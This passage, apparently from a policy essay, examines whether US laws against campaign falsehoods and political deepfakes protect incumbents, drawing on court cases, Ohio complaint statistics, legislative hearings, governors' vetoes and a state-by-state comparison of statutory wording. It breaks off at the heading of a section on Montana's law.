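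The Sedition Act of 1798 was in some respects milder than the English law of the time, because it required malicious intent and let defendants argue that their statements were true. But many of the charges concerned opinions, which nobody can prove. The first person jailed under the act was Matthew Lyon, a congressman from Vermont who had accused Adams of a thirst for pomp. Lyon served four months, and voters reelected him while he was in jail. In 1800 a court sentenced the journalist James Callender to nine months in jail and a $200 fine for a book that attacked Adams and that Jefferson had encouraged.

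No modern election law favors officeholders so openly in its wording. But the act served the governing party more than incumbents in general, since Lyon was an incumbent too. It also failed to keep Adams in office. Jefferson campaigned against the act, won, and pardoned those convicted under it.

States later passed their own laws against lies in campaigns. Minnesota has had one since 1893, and North Carolina passed one in 1931. These laws protected every candidate, so a challenger could use them against an incumbent. Between 2014 and 2023, courts ruled against four of the state laws.

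### Complaints by incumbents in Ohio and Massachusetts

Ohio banned making false statements about candidates with actual malice, meaning knowingly or recklessly. Anyone could complain to the Ohio Elections Commission, which could refer a case to prosecutors. A first offense carried up to six months in prison or a $5,000 fine.

Steven Driehaus, a Democratic congressman from Cincinnati, filed a complaint under this law about a month before the 2010 election. The Susan B. Anthony List, a group that opposes abortion, had said in a press release that Driehaus voted for "taxpayer-funded abortion" by voting for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. A panel of the commission found probable cause that the group had broken the law. The group had also planned a billboard, but its owner had refused to display the message after receiving a letter that threatened commission proceedings,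 according to the Supreme Court opinion quoted in Reason's *Supreme Court Rules 9-0 for Susan B. Anthony List*. Driehaus lost the election and withdrew the complaint, so the commission never decided whether the accusation was false, which would have depended largely on what counts as taxpayer funding.

Driehaus lost his seat despite the complaint. But the threat of commission proceedings had helped keep criticism of a sitting congressman off a billboard, without any finding that the criticism was untrue.

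SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* records that in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the group could challenge Ohio's law in federal court without waiting for a new complaint. Two years later a federal appeals court struck the law down. In *Susan B. Anthony List, et al. v. Driehaus, et al*, Chief Judge Cole (2016) accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections but found the law poorly suited to protecting them. The law covered trivial lies, even one about a candidate's shoe size, and applied to messengers such as billboard companies. The commission could not dismiss frivolous complaints before a hearing, and its final rulings often came too late to help the victim of a real lie.

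Massachusetts had a similar law, and the case that ended it fits the self-protection critique best. In October 2014 a political committee called Jobs First mailed brochures against Brian Mannal, an incumbent state representative. Mannal, a lawyer who had represented defendants at public expense, had sponsored a bill to help sex offenders qualify for publicly funded lawyers. The brochures accused him of "[h]elping [h]imself" and of choosing convicted felons over families' safety.

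Two weeks before the election, Mannal applied for a criminal complaint against Melissa Lucas, the committee's chairwoman and treasurer. Mannal also held a press conference and put out a notice suggesting that the brochures "could put her behind bars". The committee then held back a radio advertisement about Mannal's record on sex offenders. Mannal won by 205 votes. A court official held the first hearing in December, more than a month after the election, and then charged Lucas with two counts.

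In *Commonwealth vs. Melissa Lucas*, Justice Cordy (2015), writing for the state's highest court, struck the law down and dismissed the charges. The state's own lawyers had suggested that the court could dismiss the charges without ruling on the law, because the brochures expressed opinions and the law covered only statements of fact. If they were right, Mannal had obtained a criminal charge over speech that was never illegal. Nobody can know whether the radio advertisement would have moved 103 votes from Mannal to the opponent, enough to change the result. But an incumbent in a very close race had persuaded critics to stop advertising before any judge had looked at what they said.

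### A citizens' group in Minnesota and a challenger in North Carolina

The Minnesota case involved no candidates. The state had extended its law to false statements about ballot questions in 1988, and volunteers who campaigned against new taxes and borrowing for schools challenged it. The Eighth Circuit's *281 Care Committee, et al v. Ross Arneson, et al* (2011) describes the complaint that a rival citizens' group brought against one of their groups in 2006. An administrative judge found enough in the complaint to hold a hearing. A panel dismissed it several months later, after the accused had spent more than $1,900 on legal fees.

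A later ruling describes what appears to be the same dispute, in which supporters of a $25.6 million school bond challenged seventeen statements in their opponents' campaign material. A judge dismissed fourteen of the challenges at the start, and the panel rejected the other three after a hearing. One of those three concerned a campaigner's claim that an architecture firm had offered free World Series tickets as a bribe.

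The closest thing to an official's complaint came from a school superintendent in another district. In November 2007, after voters there rejected a funding proposal, the superintendent told reporters that the district was investigating the opponents' "false" information. The opponents took this as a threat of legal action and said that fear of the law kept them out of a school-funding campaign elsewhere in 2008. A superintendent is not on the ballot but has an obvious interest in the school budget.

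In North Carolina, the accused was the incumbent attorney general, Josh Stein, who ran for reelection in 2020 against Jim O'Neill, a county district attorney. O'Neill accused Stein of failing to act on more than 15,000 untested rape kits, which hold forensic evidence from sexual assaults. Stein responded with an advertisement in which Juliette Grimmett, a survivor of sexual assault, said that O'Neill had "left 1,500 rape kits on a shelf". O'Neill blamed the police for the backlog. That September, a committee supporting him complained about the advertisement to the State Board of Elections, according to the Fourth Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court that later heard the case.

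The board recommended no action. Wake County District Attorney Lorrin Freeman still asked state investigators to look further (UNC School of Government, 2023). Freeman later stepped aside and left the case to a senior assistant, according to the Free Speech Center. Stein had won by 13,622 votes out of 5.4 million, the Carolina Journal reported.

In August 2022, almost two years after the complaint, a grand jury sought indictments of Stein, his chief of staff and the campaign manager, the ABA Journal reported. The Fourth Circuit blocked any prosecution the next day. In February 2023 it held that the law probably violated the First Amendment, partly because the law punished lies about candidates but not lies about anyone else. The court called this "textbook content discrimination", according to the ABA Journal.

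Stein, who was attorney general at the time and has since become governor, came close to a criminal charge under a law that protected challengers as much as incumbents. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such laws simply serve the people in power. But O'Neill, whose supporters had accused Stein, was a sitting prosecutor rather than an outsider, and both sides had the money and legal knowledge to fight.

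### The cost of a complaint before any ruling

The courts in the Ohio, Massachusetts and Minnesota cases worried more about the harm a complaint does before anyone rules on it than about convictions. In the second Minnesota ruling, *281 Care Committee, et al v. Ross Arneson, et al*, Judge Beam (2014) wrote that "the real potential damage is done at the time a complaint is filed".

In Ohio, for example, when a complaint was filed within 90 days of a general election, the commission had to convene a panel within three days, or seven if it had good reason for delay. The panel decided only whether there was probable cause. It did not have to hear evidence, and it could meet without the accused. But the hearing was public, the commission had to notify the press, and reporters often described a finding of probable cause as a finding that someone had lied. The complainant could then put that finding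 in an advertisement. The accused had to hire a lawyer and answer demands for documents during the busiest days of the campaign. They could rarely get a full hearing, let alone a court ruling, before the vote, and the complainant could drop the case afterward.

A complainant could gain all this even if the complaint had no merit. The commission could order someone who filed a frivolous complaint to pay costs, but only after a hearing, and by then the political damage was done.

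Ohio's legislature probably intended the quick hearing to help victims of last-minute lies. Under an earlier version of the law, the commission ruled only after it finished investigating, which was fairer to the accused but of little use to a candidate whose election was days away. A ruling before the vote has to rest on little evidence, because a careful one usually takes until after the vote. Minnesota modeled its procedure on Ohio's in 2004.

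Minnesota's lawyers argued that true speech in reply is not always enough, because a lie may come out too late to answer and a poorly funded group may be unable to make itself heard over a rich opponent. Beam replied that a campaign too short for an answer is also too short for the state's complaint process. That is a good answer to the claim that the process corrects lies in time, but a weaker answer to the claim that it deters them, because a campaign may drop a planned lie for fear of a penalty that would come months later. The same fear can also make people drop true statements, and neither side had evidence on which effect was larger.

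Incumbents may benefit more from this tactic because they usually have more money for lawyers, and $1,900 is a large bill for volunteers. But filing a complaint costs little and attracts news coverage, which a challenger with a small advertising budget may need more than an incumbent does.

### What the Ohio commission's records show

In 2014, Ohio's attorney general, Mike DeWine, had staff defending the state's law before the Supreme Court, but he also arranged for unpaid outside lawyers to file a separate brief explaining what was wrong with it. That brief, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Ohio Attorney General Michael DeWine* (Jaffe and Smith, 2014), contains the best figures on complaints. It shows how the commission disposed of those about false statements in candidate campaigns between 2001 and 2010.

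| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Panel found no probable cause | 260 | 51% |
| Complainant withdrew or stopped pursuing the case | 112 | 22% |
| Commission dismissed the case after a hearing | 48 | 9% |
| Commission found a violation | 90 | 18% |

More than four in five of these 510 complaints ended without a finding against the accused. But the commission found a violation in 90 (65 percent) of the 138 cases it decided after the preliminary stage, so the law was not only a tool for harassment.

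Jaffe and Smith took the withdrawals, which typically came after the election, as a sign that many complainants had wanted only a finding of probable cause before the vote. That may be right, but a candidate with a sound complaint also has little reason to keep paying a lawyer after the election. Jaffe and Smith also found that 16 of 21 complaints about ballot questions in 2010 and 2011 had reached a panel within a week of the election. The timing looks tactical, but campaigns also do much of their advertising in the final weeks, so honest complaints would tend to arrive then too.

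Courts overturned some of the commission's findings. In a case involving a health care workers' union, the commission found a violation by 4 votes to 3 the day before the election, and an appeals court reversed the decision about a year and a half later. In another case, the campaign manager of Ohio's incumbent secretary of state, the official who oversees the state's elections, complained about the challenger, Bryan Flannery. The commission found violations, and the courts overturned them nearly two years after the election. Few people appealed because winning could no longer affect the election, so these reversals are weak evidence of how often the commission was wrong.

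Jaffe and Smith did not separate complaints by incumbents from complaints by challengers. The Ohio figures can show that people abused the process, but showing that incumbents abused it more than others would require that breakdown and some idea of how often each group was the subject of false statements.

Incumbents complained in two of the four court cases, a challenger's supporters in one and a citizens' group in another, but four cases are too few to show how often complaints come from incumbents. They are also unrepresentative, because each became well known when someone who objected to a complaint sued or appealed. A candidate who used one of these laws to stop a plain lie would probably not appear in a constitutional case. One such lie is a false claim to be the incumbent. In 1986 a Michigan appeals court upheld an order against a campaign that had falsely suggested its candidate was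 the sitting judge. *The Right to Lie with AI?*, by Stewart and Littau, discusses that case alongside the later rulings. A ban on falsely claiming to be the incumbent mainly benefits incumbents, but it also stops voters from being misled about a fact that anyone can check.

Stewart and Littau expect deepfake laws to face the same constitutional problems as the older laws, particularly since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alvarez*. But deepfake laws have one advantage, because whether a candidate spoke the words in a video is usually a simpler question than the ones in the disputes over Driehaus, Mannal and O'Neill. Those disputes were about how to describe real votes, bills and evidence backlogs, and reasonable people could disagree about each. An official may be able to decide a deepfake complaint faster, but the accused can still spend time and money responding to it before the decision.

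## How the bills were written and passed

Legislators explain their bills in committee hearings, floor speeches and online posts, and these statements are the most direct evidence of whether they were thinking of voters or of themselves. The statements show what problem the sponsors thought they were solving, though they can't establish whom a law helps.

### Politicians as targets

Critics often cite California governor Gavin Newsom. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a video in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire". Its creator had captioned it as a parody, according to Fox Business' *Newsom signs election ‘deepfake’ ban, Musk claps back resharing AI-altered video*, but Musk's post left that out. GovTech reported that Newsom responded that "manipulating a voice in an 'ad' like this one should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks. In September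 Newsom quoted the earlier post and added, "I just signed a bill to make this illegal", according to The Blaze's *Gavin Newsom tries to ban AI memes*. The video's creator, Christopher Kohls, sued.

Newsom's posts are damaging because he promised, as governor, to outlaw a particular piece of political mockery, but they are weaker evidence that the laws protect incumbents. The Daily Dot noted that California's bills were already in progress when he first posted, and Harris was running for an open presidency. Newsom was defending a political ally, which is closer to seeking party advantage than to protecting incumbents.

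The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes an ad that targeted Newsom two years later. In it, he operates a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks the next governor and was "created to make sure that nothing ever changes". The ad accuses the people in power of entrenching themselves, and few viewers would think the robot was real. If a law covered this ad, critics would have a much better example of incumbents protecting themselves than the Harris parody.

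The Texas sponsor, Dade Phelan, had a personal grievance. Phelan, a Republican and former Speaker of the state House, survived a difficult primary in 2024 and then filed several bills on political advertising. One of them, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 366*, would have required a label on ads showing "an officeholder's or candidate's appearance, speech, or conduct that did not occur in reality". It would have applied to officeholders, candidates, political committees, and anyone who spent more than $100 on political advertising in a reporting period or ran such ads for pay. Violators would have faced up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine, according to FOX 4's *Political ad transparency bill passes Texas House*.

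The Texas Tribune (2025) describes mailers and ads from Phelan's primary that made false statements about him and his record. HB 366 was a poor remedy for that part of the campaign, because a label on altered images and recordings would do nothing about false statements in print. Phelan also told the House that some voters refused to believe Donald Trump had endorsed his primary opponent, although Trump had. Phelan offered this as proof that fakes confuse voters, but it also suggests that the confusion hurt the challenger, who lost some of the benefit of a genuine endorsement.

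The Texas House passed HB 366 by 102 votes to 40, over objections from hard-line conservatives that the state could jail people for silly memes. LegiPlex's *Texas House Bill HB366* records no Senate vote, and the bill died when the session ended. The Senate had unanimously passed a similar bill in March, which also died. Most members of both chambers evidently wanted a new law, but neither chamber passed the other's version, so incumbents gained no protection from either bill.

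Brad Thomas, a Republican who sponsored Georgia's HB 986, used a deepfake to make other legislators feel like targets. At a Senate committee hearing in March 2024, the audience heard an AI-generated voice of Colton Moore, a senator who opposed the bill and was not in the room, arguing for it. The voice asked how using "my biometric data" to support a policy Moore opposed could be someone else's First Amendment right, according to The Current (2024). A notice on the screen identified the voice as AI-generated. The committee approved the bill with one dissenting vote.

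The demonstration appealed to politicians' interest in controlling their own voices, but Thomas's main argument was that fakes could cause "confusion about the administration of an election". Todd Jones, another Republican, combined the two concerns on the House floor. He said voters must know what candidates believe, and they cannot if someone is deceptively using "your name, your image, your likeness" (Niesse, 2024). The House members he was addressing were candidates themselves. Both interests are real, and legislators could vote for the bill because of both.

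HB 986 applied only to people working with parties, candidates and political committees, so its sponsors were proposing to restrict themselves and their rivals more than the public. Thomas said Moore, who had posted an AI image of Nikki Haley riding a pink rhinoceros, could have kept posting such images. But violators would have faced two to five years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. The Senate set the bill aside a week after the committee approved it. A successor passed both chambers in 2025 but did not become law, according to Public Citizen.

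### What legislators said in committee

Goldberg (2025), in *States Legislating Against Digital Deception*, looked for legislators' concerns more systematically. Fourteen states had enacted political deepfake laws by the end of April 2024, and Goldberg found recordings of 42 hearings on them with the help of legislative staff. New York and Mississippi dropped out of the sample because Goldberg excluded floor debates, and New Mexico and Oregon because their legislative websites would not open from outside the United States. That left 25 committee hearings on ten bills, from California, Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas, Utah, Washington and Wisconsin. Goldberg transcribed the hearings, marked each harm that speakers feared, and then grouped the harms into themes.

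Legislators talked most about information, worrying that voters might believe something false or not know that what they were watching had been manipulated. They talked less about threats to election security, such as foreign interference, and about damage to candidates' reputations. Marc Berman, who wrote California's 2019 law, gave three committees nearly the same speech about foreign disinformation and told senators that voters had a right to know when media were manipulated. In Indiana, Julia Olthoff argued that campaign strategists might reconsider an ad if they had to admit that it was not completely honest.

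When reputation did come up, some legislators spoke openly about their own stake in it. Alex Rizo of Florida reminded colleagues that they all campaigned and that "all of us are susceptible". Ilana Rubel of Idaho said that a deepfake "could happen to anybody on this committee" and that a cosponsor of the bill had been a victim of manipulated media in the previous race. Rubel had made a deepfake of a colleague but did not show it.

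Committee members also asked why candidates could not sue for defamation. Sponsors answered that the standard was too hard to meet. A legislator who wants an easier claim is asking for some of the protection that the Supreme Court took from officials in *Sullivan*, when it required them to prove actual malice. A less selfish reason to want one is that a defamation case is unlikely to end before the election.

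Goldberg then compared the testimony with the statutes and found that "the focus shifts from the information environment to candidates". Every sampled law with civil penalties let candidates sue, and Washington's let only candidates sue. Several laws required intent to injure a candidate or a candidate's reputation. This roughly matches the self-protection critique, which predicts that legislators will talk about voters in public and then write remedies for politicians.

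Even a law written purely for voters' benefit might let candidates sue, because the person in a fake video usually knows first that it is fake and has the most reason to act quickly. But Utah also lets ordinary citizens sue, and Michigan lets organizations sue, so legislatures had other models available.

The hearings cannot reveal private motives, and a self-interested legislator would probably talk about voters anyway. Goldberg presents this kind of qualitative work as a way to build theory, not to produce general findings, and all ten bills in the sample had passed. Goldberg also concludes that the new laws are necessary because older election laws mostly cover other conduct, such as voter intimidation and fraudulent fundraising.

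Nobody in the 25 hearings named what researchers call the "liar's dividend", the advantage a politician gains by dismissing a genuine recording as a fake. Only Bryan Hughes, a Texas senator, and Robert Weissman, who testified for Public Citizen, alluded to it. This omission is more suspicious than anything legislators said in the hearings, because the liar's dividend harms voters and helps dishonest officials. Still, legislators had some reason to leave it out, since a rule about labeling fakes could do little to stop someone from lying about a real recording.

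### The New Hampshire robocall and the campaign for legislation

The best-known American example of a political deepfake that directly threatened voters came from New Hampshire. Shortly before the January 2024 primary, voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice that told them not to vote. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had paid for the calls, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, according to WABE's *A proposed Georgia deepfake election interference law could return*. Biden was an incumbent, but anyone who stayed home because of the calls lost a vote, whichever candidate they preferred.

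According to Public Citizen's list, five states had enacted political deepfake laws by the end of 2023, and 16 more, including New Hampshire, did so during 2024. The timing suggests that the New Hampshire robocall helped, but it cannot have started the movement. Michigan, Minnesota and Washington had passed their laws in 2023, and a Wisconsin committee held a hearing on that state's bill two weeks before the New Hampshire primary. A presidential election year would probably have produced more bills anyway.

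The Biden robocall is also an awkward precedent for laws that cover only deepfakes of candidates. Such laws would reach that call but miss a fake election official giving the wrong date for the vote. Louisiana legislators addressed part of this problem in 2026 by passing a separate law on robocalls. According to Phelps Dunbar's *Louisiana Targets AI Use in Political Communications and Digital Content* (2026), it requires disclosure whenever AI mimics a "public figure", a term that includes elected officials and people who are merely famous.

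Outside groups also pressed for the laws. Public Citizen, whose staff are not elected officials, testified for them. In Virginia, BigMoneyOutVA, a volunteer group that campaigns for tighter campaign finance rules, supported a 2025 bill partly because it would show voters who was paying to influence elections. But the first reason it gave, in the House of Delegates' *Public Comments for* the bill, was a benefit to politicians, that the bill "protects candidates/legislators from obscure ads".

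### Why bipartisan votes do not answer the critique

According to Public Citizen, legislators from both parties have supported political deepfake laws in every state that has enacted them. Bills that failed to become law also won large majorities. The final votes below come from The Texas Tribune, LegiScan's *GA HB986*, LegiPlex and LegiScan's *LA HB459*.

| Bill | House vote | Senate vote | Outcome |
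|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia HB 986 (2024) | 148–22 | None | Died in the Senate |
| Texas HB 366 (2025) | 102–40 | None | Died in the Senate |
| Virginia HB 2479 (2025) | 76–22 | 23–17 | Vetoed |
| Louisiana HB 459 (2026) | 83–9 | 37–0 | Signed |

Such bipartisan votes are good evidence that one party did not write the bills to hurt the other. They are weak evidence on whether incumbents of both parties wrote the bills to protect themselves, as they did with California's 2001 redistricting map, since no incumbent wants to appear in a fake video and challengers have no vote in the legislature.

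The opposition is more informative. In Texas and Georgia, much of it came from the right wing of the Republican Party, whose activists often try to unseat more established Republicans in primaries. That fits the idea that insurgents expected the laws to hurt them. But Steve Gooch, who was the majority leader and not an insurgent, cast the only vote against Georgia's bill in the Senate committee.

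Failed bills are the best evidence against a strong version of the critique. Seventeen states have never enacted a political deepfake law. Public Citizen lists at least one bill in each, and in 11 of them a bill passed at least one chamber before stalling. Most bills fail, often for lack of time, but one would expect legislators to make time for these if they were as valuable to incumbents as a safe district.

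### The governors who refused

In June 2024 Jeff Landry, Louisiana's Republican governor, vetoed two bills on the same day. HB 154 would have banned realistic fakes made to deceive voters or injure a candidate's reputation, and SB 97 would have required disclosure. In his message on HB 154, Landry (2024) praised the effort to prevent false attacks but cited "serious First Amendment concerns" and wrote that the law was "far from settled". He gave nearly the same reasons for rejecting SB 97. In both messages he wrote that the state should study AI first, and noted that the bills' sponsors had voted for a resolution calling for such a study.

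In March 2025, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed HB 2479, and the House let the veto stand. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had urged the veto in a letter by McIsaac (2025), *R Street Institute Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin*. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which defends free speech, had also lobbied against the bill. FIRE's *Victory in Virginia! Gov. Youngkin defends free speech by vetoing bill* argues that the bill defined "altered" media so loosely that cropping a photograph might count. In its example, a shop owner buys a newspaper ad criticizing a mayor who is running for reelection and includes a slightly edited, unflattering picture. The mayor could have sued even if nothing in the ad was misleading. FIRE also objected that a compulsory label might make voters distrust an accurate ad.

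That example is a much clearer case of self-protection than a fabricated confession, because an incumbent could have used the law against truthful criticism. A court might not have read the bill so broadly. Virginia legislators tried again with *Senate Bill No. 141* (2026), but the state was not among the five that enacted laws in the first half of that year.

The vetoes show that officeholders do not always accept protection when a legislature offers it. Youngkin had less need of it than most, since Virginia does not let governors serve consecutive terms. But Landry issued his veto even though he could run again in 2027.

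Governor Landry changed course on June 9, 2026, and signed HB 459, by Mandie Landry, the Democratic legislator who had written the 2024 bill banning fakes. The new law requires a label, and violating it with intent to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive voters can bring up to two years in prison. One of the bills vetoed in 2024 also required a label, so the move from a ban to a label does not explain the governor's signature. The First Amendment question had not become easier either, since a federal judge had by then struck down on those grounds California's 2024 law against distributing deceptive election content. Two more years of study may have changed the governor's mind, or AI ads may have become harder to ignore. A critic would add that the governor's reelection campaign was a year away, but one signature is weak evidence that the campaign was the reason.

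The legislature was more wary of HB 459 than the final vote suggests. Thirty-four House members opposed the bill when it first passed in May, but only nine opposed the version negotiated with the Senate. Mandie Landry told the Louisiana Radio Network (2026) that many colleagues had hesitated over how far to go, and she expected some of them to want a stricter law next session. They had voted before many of the AI attack ads appeared in the Republican runoff for US Senate between Julia Letlow and John Fleming. Neither candidate held the seat, so the ads pushing Louisiana toward a stricter law did not target the incumbent. Mandie Landry nevertheless described the line between satire and abuse from a politician's point of view, asking whether an ad was making fun of "us" or trying to "actually harm our reputation".

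### Congress and the federal executive

Members of Congress have proposed both candidate-focused and voter-focused laws. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) with Josh Hawley, a Republican, and three other senators. It would ban materially deceptive AI-generated media about candidates for federal office, and was still in committee in mid-2026. *Merkley, Padilla Lead Effort to Fight Back Against Voter Suppression*, from the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, outlines the FAIR Elections Act, which would ban false AI content intended to suppress votes or target election workers. The bill shows that legislators can write a bill about election fakes without focusing on candidates' reputations.

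Federal officials have also tried to override, or preempt, state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has fought each attempt since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have suspended some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The laws at risk were those on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Political deepfake laws regulate what people distribute, not how companies build models, so they would probably not have been suspended.

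The White House proposed a different bargain that month, offering to support several online safety bills if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). One of those bills was the NO FAKES Act, which would give people legal control over digital copies of their voice and likeness. Depending on the wording, politicians could lose the protection of state deepfake laws and gain a federal right to sue that does not expire after election day.

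## What the laws cover

A political deepfake law can favor incumbents through its definitions. These determine whose likeness the law protects, what a distributor must have known or intended, whether a fake has to be harmful, and how long the election window lasts.

Nine state laws show how much these choices vary. The oldest, Texas's *S.B. No. 751* (2019), passed both chambers with only three votes against. Minnesota's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* and a section of the *Michigan Election Law* date from 2023. California's *Assembly Bill No. 2839*, Hawaii's *Act 191* and New Mexico's *HB 182 (Campaign Reporting Act)* followed in 2024. The newest are Montana's *SB 25* (2025), Maryland's *Senate Bill 141* and Louisiana's *House Bill No. 459* (2026). Courts have struck down the Hawaii and California laws, but the wording still shows what those legislatures wanted to restrict.

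| Law | Whose likeness | Knowledge that the item is fake | Intent or harm | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (2019) | Any real person, in video only | Maker must intend to deceive | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | 30 days |
| Minnesota (2023, amended 2024) | Anyone who has not consented | Knowing or reckless | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | 90 days before a party convention, and from the start of absentee voting |
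| Michigan (2023) | Any individual | Knowing | Intent to harm a candidate and to deceive voters, with both results likely | 90 days |
| California (2024) | Candidates, elected officials, election officials, voting equipment | Knowing or reckless | Likely harm to a candidate or to confidence in the result | 120 days before, and for election officials and equipment 60 days after |
| Hawaii (2024) | Any individual, in an advertisement | Reckless | Disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | February to the general election, in even years |
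| New Mexico (2024) | Anyone who has not consented | Knowing | Intent to change votes by misleading people, with that result likely | 90 days |
| Montana (2025) | Candidates and parties on the ballot | Knew or should have known | Intent to injure reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter" | From 60 days before voting starts |
| Maryland (2026) | Depends on the false information, not on who appears | Knowing or reckless | Use of the fake to produce materially false information | All year |
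| Louisiana (2026) | Candidates and elected officials subject to recall | No stated standard | For punishment, intent to injure reputation "or to otherwise deceive a voter" | All year |

### Whose likeness the laws protect

The laws in Texas, Minnesota, Michigan, New Mexico and Hawaii cover a fake of any individual, as long as it has some link to a candidate's prospects or to how people vote. For example, an incumbent sheriff's supporters might fabricate a video in which a popular retired judge endorses the sheriff. New Mexico's law would cover the video because the judge did not consent and the supporters meant to mislead voters. Montana's law would not, because it applies only to deepfakes of a candidate or party on the ballot, and nobody in the video is running for office. In this case the broader law better protects voters and the challenger.

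Only Montana, Louisiana and California name officeholders as a protected group, and each attaches a condition. Montana requires that the person be on the ballot. Louisiana protects an "elected official subject to recall". Voters in a recall decide only whether to remove the official, so this clause helps only officeholders. Leaving recalls out would be strange, though, since people can deceive voters in a recall as easily as in any other election. Louisiana's law also applies only to communications that urge a vote, so it does not protect officials from ordinary political argument between elections.

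For officials who were not running for office, California's law covered a fake only if it showed them doing or saying something connected with an election. The fake also had to be likely to hurt a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in the result. The California Legislature gave the example of a robocall in the governor's voice telling people their polling place had moved. Banning that call protects an officeholder from impersonation, but it most benefits the voters who would have gone to the wrong place.

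New Mexico's law defines "election" to exclude federal, municipal and school board races, so it protects candidates for the legislature but apparently not candidates for Congress or mayor. This gap more likely exists because legislators added the deepfake rules to an existing statute on campaign reporting and kept its definitions than because they set out to protect themselves.

### What a distributor must know

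Michigan and New Mexico require actual knowledge that the item is false, which is the hardest standard for a complainant to meet. Minnesota and Maryland also accept recklessness, which roughly means ignoring a serious possibility that the item is fake. California did too, so its standard matched the actual malice that *Sullivan* requires officials to prove when they sue for defamation. Montana's standard, "knew or should have known", is much lower and covers a person who believed an image was real but would have discovered the truth by checking.

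The Texas law applies only to someone who creates a video with intent to deceive and also causes its publication, so a person who only shares it commits no offense. The law doesn't cover still images or audio recordings. A later bill would have added both, along with AI-written text, but it failed.

A low standard is hardest on campaigns that cannot check what they share, such as a challenger's volunteers with no lawyer or researcher. But if those volunteers were the victims, they would struggle to meet a high standard, because they would have to prove what an anonymous distributor knew.

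Legislators in Michigan and Minnesota raised the standard of fault in their deepfake laws, although a lower standard would have given them more protection. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5144* covered reckless distributors when it was introduced, but the final law covers only those who know the item is false. Minnesota's original law included people who should have known, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024), and legislators replaced that phrase with "reckless disregard". Hawaii lowered its standard: the first version of its bill (Hawaii Legislature, 2024) required an intention to harm a candidate or to change votes by deception, while the final act required only reckless disregard of the risk.

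### Harm and realism

Proving that a fake changed an election's result is impossible before the vote and nearly impossible afterward, so legislatures have instead asked whether harm was likely and, in some states, intended. Michigan has the most demanding test. The distributor must intend both to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects and to change votes by deceiving people, and both results must be reasonably likely. New Mexico requires only the intent to change votes by deception and the likelihood of doing so. California required likely harm but no intent to cause it.

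Hawaii's law required a "risk" of harming a candidate or changing votes, which excluded very little because any effective attack carries that risk. Texas, Minnesota, Montana and Louisiana require a harmful or deceptive intent, but not that the deepfake be likely to succeed. Intent to injure a candidate is a poor test because people who make honest attack ads have it too, as does a critic who publishes a genuine recording of a mayor taking a bribe.

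The laws' coverage therefore depends mostly on the requirement that a fake be convincing. *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025) compared 18 states and found that 13 required the content to be believable to a reasonable person. The advocacy group Common Cause relied on this requirement when it defended California's law, arguing that the law did not cover anything "obviously fake, jokey, cartoonish, or satirical".

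New Mexico's definition of "materially deceptive media" does not require that the media be likely to mislead anyone. This matters little for the criminal offense, because prosecutors must show that the fake was likely to mislead voters. But the New Mexico Legislature also required a disclosure label on any advertisement containing such media, whether or not it is likely to mislead. An AI-made cartoon of a governor stuffing money into a suitcase would need a label if the governor had not consented to it, while a convincing AI image of the governor rescuing flood victims would not need one if the governor's own campaign had made it.

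### How long the ban lasts

A longer window restricts more criticism, and it may protect incumbents before it protects their challengers. Hawaii's window ran for about nine months of every even-numbered year. In February an incumbent may already be a candidate while the eventual challenger is still deciding whether to run. Hawaii's test of harm to the prospects of "a candidate" could then cover a fake of the incumbent but not one of the undecided rival. Its alternative test, a risk of changing votes, might have protected the rival in some cases.

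WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* puts the typical window at 60 to 120 days, but windows can merge when elections are close together. *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details* (Goldberg, 2025) gives the example of California, where the 120 days applied before "any election" in the state. By Goldberg's dates, the November 2024 general election and the special primary and election that followed would have created an unbroken ban on fakes of candidates from July 8, 2024, to April 29, 2025. The law also covered fakes of election officials for 60 days after a vote, so that ban would have lasted until June 28. A court blocked most of the law in October 2024, so most of this long ban never took effect.

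Goldberg recommends that the laws cover the 60 days before an election, which leaves time for a lawsuit before the vote, and expects journalists to correct fakes that appear earlier. Journalists are more likely to correct a fake of a governor than one of a challenger in a town with no newspaper.

Minnesota's ban now applies for a shorter period than many summaries suggest. It originally covered the 90 days before an election, but that window now applies only before a party's nominating convention. Before a primary or general election, the ban starts when absentee voting begins. The convention rule helps whoever is depicted in a deepfake while party activists are choosing a nominee, which could be the incumbent or a challenger from the same party.

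Neither 2026 law in the table has a fixed window. An earlier version of Louisiana's bill had a 60-day window, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Green Sheet Redigest* (2026). The final act is instead limited to communications that a reader could only take as an appeal for a vote, and a court would consider, among other factors, how close the election is. This is more flexible than a fixed window, but it is harder for someone planning an ad in the spring to know whether the law applies.

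### Montana's wording

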